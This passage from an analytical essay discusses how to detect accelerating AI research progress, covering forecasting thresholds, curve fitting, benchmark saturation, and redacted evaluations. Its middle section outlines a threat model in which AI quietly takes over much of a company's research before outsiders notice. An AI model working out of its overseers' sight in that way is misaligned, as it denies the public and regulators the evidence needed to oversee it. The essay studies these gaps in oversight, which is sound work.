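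Waiting for stronger proof uses up that time. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow three times as fast as before over some two-year period. If the pace tripled overnight and stayed there, meeting this test would take the full two years, or about five months if the pace rose tenfold.

A real acceleration also needn't come from a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted straight and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models. People had found a new kind of training and were scaling it up. Similarly, the faster rise in Anthropic's scores could be a one-time change of pace. A feedback loop would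 become the better explanation if the trend kept getting steeper without faster growth in compute.

Benchmarks can also hide an acceleration when models get close to the maximum score. If a model starts at 50% and its odds of solving a typical problem quadruple every year, its score rises to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. The yearly gains shrink from 30 points to 14 to 4, even though the model is improving at a steady rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. Todd estimated that Claude Mythos could complete tasks of around 40 hours half the time, but the longest task in METR's set was 30 hours.

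Harder tests help only if outsiders can run them on the relevant models. Companies use new models internally first, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that AI could therefore take over much of the research before anyone outside notices. Companies may also deliberately make the released versions weaker at AI research. METR quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that limit how much the model helps people build frontier language models. Tests of the released version could underestimate what AI can do for Anthropic's own researchers.

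Reviewers with inside access can avoid these problems, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show that the public may still not see the most useful evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate figures on how a company divides its compute as highly sensitive, because competitors could learn about its resources and productivity. They suggest that companies report these figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. But those totals could hide an acceleration at one company.
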